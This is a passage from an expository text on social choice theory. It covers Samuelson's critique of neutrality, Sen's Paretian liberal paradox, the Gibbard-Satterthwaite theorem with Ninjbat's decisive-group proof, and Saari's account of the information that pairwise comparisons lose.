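Samuelson thought neutrality was "gratuitous" and far too close to the theorem's conclusion. In his counterexample, two people who both like chocolate have 100 chocolates to share. Suppose Ana has all 100. Many people would think it better to give one of them to Ben, though Ana would prefer to keep it. Ana and Ben disagree in the same way about any transfer from her to him. So if society prefers that Ben get one chocolate, neutrality requires it to prefer that he get all 100.

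Feldman and Serrano answer that society need not approve the first transfer. It could rank the two divisions as equally good, and neutrality would then require it to rank all divisions as equally good. This is consistent, but much of Samuelson's point still holds, because society must then be indifferent between an equal split and giving one person everything. They also note that majority voting is neutral, as is every procedure that counts preferences without weighing their strength.

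A rule can avoid this result without comparing utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin work out an example similar to one that Samuelson sketched in 1977. Their rule starts with a reference bundle, such as society's whole stock of goods, and finds the fraction of it that each person considers as good as their own share. It then ranks allocations by the lowest of these fractions. With the chocolates, the lowest fraction is 0 when Ana has everything, 0.01 after one transfer and 0.5 after fifty, and then it falls. The rule therefore approves the first fifty transfers and rejects the rest. It uses only individual preferences, treats people alike and satisfies weak Pareto, but it violates neutrality.

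When there are several goods and tastes can vary, this rule also violates IIA, because it depends on people's preferences about fractions of the reference bundle. Rejecting neutrality therefore gives a reason to question IIA as well. Fleurbaey and Mongin observe that the field expansion lemma amounts to a statement of neutrality, which Arrow's proof derives from IIA, weak Pareto and transitivity. They therefore consider Samuelson close to inconsistent for condemning neutrality while praising Arrow's independence condition.

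### Sen's liberal paradox

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen 1970) shows that no rule satisfying unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and minimal liberalism can always avoid cycles. Minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each be decisive, in both directions, over at least one pair of alternatives, reflecting the idea that some choices are a person's own business. Neutrality would extend this power to other pairs, but Sen's proof does not need that.

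In Sen's example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, and would least like it to go unread.

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

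Suppose each person may decide whether to read the book himself or leave it unread.

| Social preference | What licenses it |
|---|---|
| Nobody reading is better than Prude reading | Prude's right over his own reading |
| Lewd reading is better than nobody reading | Lewd's right over his own reading |
| Prude reading is better than Lewd reading | Weak Pareto, since both prefer it |

These three preferences form a cycle. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to handle this profile. The proof does not use IIA, because every step concerns the same profile, and it does not use transitivity either. Endriss (2019), in *Impossibility Theorems*, proves a version for rules that choose winners directly, in which the rights and the Pareto principle together exclude every alternative.

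Adding IIA and transitive strict preferences would make the contradiction immediate, because field expansion would turn each person's right over one pair into power over every pair, and two people who disagree cannot both be dictators. Sen's theorem shows that the conflict remains even when each person's power is limited to his own affairs.

Minimal liberalism still partly resembles IIA. When Prude has a strict preference between reading the book and leaving it unread, that preference settles the social ranking of the two, whatever anyone thinks about Lewd reading it. But this independence applies only to the pairs that the rights cover, and its justification is personal liberty.

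### Rules that pick one winner

Strategic voting leads to another kind of impossibility. Here, a rule picks a single winner for each profile of strict rankings. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a winner they prefer by reporting a false ranking. It is unanimous if an alternative wins whenever everyone ranks it first.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that with at least three alternatives and an unrestricted domain, any rule with both properties is dictatorial, meaning that the same person's favourite always wins. Endriss (2021) notes in *Logic and Social Choice* that every dictatorial rule also has both properties, and that the theorem does not cover choices between two alternatives or rules that use chance.

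Some of the ways around Arrow's theorem work here too. Majority rule between two alternatives is strategy-proof, and so is choosing the median favourite when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. For example, if three voters report their favourite temperatures as hot, warm and cold, warm wins. The voter who prefers hot could change the result only by reporting cold, which would make the outcome colder.

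The Muller–Satterthwaite theorem of 1977 replaces strategy-proofness with monotonicity. Pacuit, in *The Logic Behind Voting*, defines a rule as monotonic if, whenever x wins at one profile, x also wins at any other profile where each person still ranks x above everything they ranked below x before. With at least three alternatives, a monotonic rule is dictatorial if it also satisfies a version of weak Pareto, under which y cannot win when everyone prefers x to y.

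This form of monotonicity is demanding because it applies even when other alternatives change places. Plurality rule fails it in the Republican primary example. When the middle group moved Rubio from first place to last, Trump rose from third to second on their ballots but lost his lead to Kasich.

### From honest reporting to independence

Strategy-proofness implies monotonicity. This means that if x wins and Ana then changes her ranking without moving any alternative from below x to above it, x still wins.

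- If Ana originally preferred y to x, she could have obtained y by falsely reporting the new ranking.
- If she originally preferred x to y, she still does, so she can now obtain x by falsely reporting the old ranking.

A strategy-proof rule excludes both cases, so x still wins. Changing the rankings of one person after another gives monotonicity for the whole profile.

Monotonicity in turn implies a form of independence. If x wins at profile P, and each person ranks x against y the same way at another profile, Q, then y cannot win at Q. The proof uses a third profile, R, formed by moving x and y to the top of everyone's ranking while keeping the two in the same order. Between P and R, nobody moves anything from below x to above it, so x wins at R by monotonicity. If y won at Q, y would also win at R by the same argument, which is impossible because a rule can pick only one winner.

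This property is weaker than IIA for rankings, since a third alternative may win at Q, but it links profiles in the same way. Strategy-proofness gives a reason for this link, though Little and Samuelson saw no reason why results at different profiles should be related. Voters can change the profile the rule receives by misreporting their rankings, so a rule meant to prevent manipulation has to coordinate its results across profiles.

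Gibbard's proof relied on Arrow's theorem. Given a strategy-proof and unanimous rule, we can define a social ranking that puts x above y if x wins when everyone moves those two to the top. This ranking satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, so it has a dictator, whose favourite always wins under the original rule. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow, 2026) also derives the theorem from Arrow's, with a computer checking every step.

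### Ninjbat's proof with decisive groups

*A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat 2018) proves the theorem directly, using counterparts of the two lemmas from Arrow's proof. Here a group is decisive over x if x wins whenever all its members rank x first, and decisive if this holds for every alternative. Ninjbat uses strategy-proofness at each step, but monotonicity is enough, so the argument below also proves the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem.

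The proof first requires a lemma that Arrow's does not: if everyone's favourite is either x or y, then x or y wins. We first consider the case where everyone ranks the other of the two second. If a third alternative, z, won, it would still win after x's supporters swapped x and y, because z stays below both. But everyone would then rank y first, so y would win by unanimity. Therefore x or y wins, and we can suppose it is x.

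Now let y's supporters return to their original rankings. If z won, the same swap by x's supporters would again contradict unanimity. If y won, it would also have won before this change, since its supporters rank it first both times. So x still wins. It also wins after its own supporters return to their original rankings, because they rank it first throughout.

The extension lemma corresponds to field expansion. Suppose x wins at a profile where everyone in group G ranks it first and everyone else ranks it last. At any other profile where G ranks x first, x has not fallen below any alternative in anyone's ranking, so it wins again. G is therefore decisive over x.

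To extend this power to y, let G rank x first and y second, while everyone else ranks z first and y last. Since G is decisive over x, x wins. Then let G swap x and y. Everyone's favourite is now y or z, so one of them must win. If z won, it would also have won before the swap, because the swap leaves z below both x and y in G's rankings. So y wins with only G's support, and G is decisive over y by the argument just given for x.

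The contraction lemma shows that a decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose Ana and Ben are jointly decisive and Cara is the only other voter.

| Voter | First profile | Second profile | Third profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | clinic, park, library | clinic, library, park | clinic, library, park |
| Ben | library, park, clinic | library, park, clinic | park, library, clinic |
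| Cara | clinic, park, library | park, clinic, library | park, library, clinic |

At the first profile, the clinic or the library must win. If the library wins, Ben gets his way even though the other two rank it last, so by the extension lemma he is decisive on his own.

Suppose the clinic wins. To reach the second profile, Ana first moves the library up to second place, and the clinic still wins because she still ranks it first. Cara then moves the park to the top. The park cannot win. If it did, it would still win after Ana moved the library to first place, but she and Ben would then both rank the library first. The library cannot win either. If it did, it would also have won before Cara's change, because she ranks it last both before and after. The clinic therefore wins at this profile, which is Condorcet's cycle.

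To reach the third profile, Ben swaps the library and the park. He ranks the clinic last either way, so it still wins. Cara then moves the clinic to last place. Everyone's favourite is now the clinic or the park, so one of them wins. If the park won, it would also have won before Cara's change, since she already ranked it first. So the clinic wins even though Ben and Cara both rank it last, and Ana alone is decisive.

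In a larger population, the other members of the decisive group take Ben's role and the outsiders take Cara's. The whole population is decisive by unanimity, so repeatedly contracting the decisive group leads to a dictator.

Ninjbat notes that the extension lemma starts from a result at one profile, whereas Sen's version of field expansion starts from power over a class of profiles. Ninjbat attributes this difference to strategy-proofness being a condition within a profile, unlike IIA. That description is debatable, because strategy-proofness compares the winners at two profiles that differ in one person's report. Monotonicity, which follows from strategy-proofness, extends the single result to other profiles.

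### The information that pairwise comparisons lose

Saari attributes Sen's paradox and Arrow's theorem to the same loss of information. Minimal liberalism, like IIA, requires a rule to decide some pairs separately, so the rule cannot distinguish transitive preferences from cyclic ones.

Condorcet's profile illustrates this. Ana ranks the clinic first, the library second and the park third. Ben's order is library, park, clinic, and Cara's is park, clinic, library. Three other voters, by contrast, have cyclic preferences. Dan and Eve both prefer the clinic to the library, the library to the park, and the park to the clinic, while Finn has the opposite preference on every pair.

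| Comparison | Condorcet's profile | Confused voters |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic over library | Ana and Cara for, Ben against | Dan and Eve for, Finn against |
| Library over park | Ana and Ben for, Cara against | Dan and Eve for, Finn against |
| Park over clinic | Ben and Cara for, Ana against | Dan and Eve for, Finn against |

Every comparison has the same two-to-one result in both groups. Among the confused voters, the resulting cycle is what the majority wants. Pairwise majority uses only the tallies, so it must return the same cycle for Ana, Ben and Cara. The points method cannot treat the groups alike, because it gives two points to each voter's first choice and Dan has no first choice.

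In the book example, the rule ignores Prude's preference between Lewd reading and nobody reading, and Lewd's preference between Prude reading and nobody reading. Reversing these two preferences therefore does not change the rule's result, but it makes both people's preferences cyclic. Both then prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading, Lewd reading to nobody reading, and nobody reading to Prude reading. Weak Pareto alone would require society to adopt that cycle.

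Restoring even a little of the lost information allows new rules. Suppose society is ranking a clinic, a library and a park, and IIA holds except that society may also check whether Ana ranks the park between the clinic and the library. Society can then follow Ana on every pair, except that when she ranks the clinic and the library next to each other, the others decide between those two by majority. The result is always an ordering, because whenever the others decide, the park is either above both or below both. Ana still has far more power than anyone else, but she is not a dictator. Saari's Intensity IIA, which is the same condition as Maskin's MIIA, restores more of the information, and the Borda count satisfies it.

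The comparison with Dan, Eve and Finn works only for rules that treat voters alike, because it reassigns preferences from one voter to another. For other rules, Saari borrows a step from a proof of Arrow's theorem to find two voters who can each change the result on a different pair. He then shows that the rule cannot distinguish whether these voters' full preferences are transitive. The explanation therefore still relies on an argument about power.

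Pairwise tallies also contain some information about whether voters' preferences are transitive. A transitive voter can support at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so three such voters can cast at most six of the nine possible votes for the cycle. Three voters who all hold the same cyclic preference cast all nine, so no transitive profile can produce the same tallies.

Losing the information that voters' preferences are transitive does not always cause a cycle. A dictatorship ignores whether the other voters' preferences are transitive, and the rule that always puts the park last ignores whether anyone's are, but neither rule ever turns transitive preferences into a cycle. Saari's extension of Arrow's theorem excludes the fixed-last-place rule by requiring that the social ranking of at least two pairs be able to change, and it excludes dictatorship separately.

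In Sen's case, ignoring some preferences is deliberate, because a right to decide what to read would mean little if society weighed other people's opinions of the choice. Saari suggests keeping the rights and suspending weak Pareto for any pair that includes an alternative under someone's control. This avoids cycles when different people's rights cover separate sets of alternatives. This result does not cover Prude and Lewd, because both their rights involve the option that nobody reads the book. But suspending weak Pareto in their case still lets society rank Lewd reading the book first, nobody reading it second and Prude reading it last. That ranking respects both rights, although both men would rather Prude read the book than Lewd.
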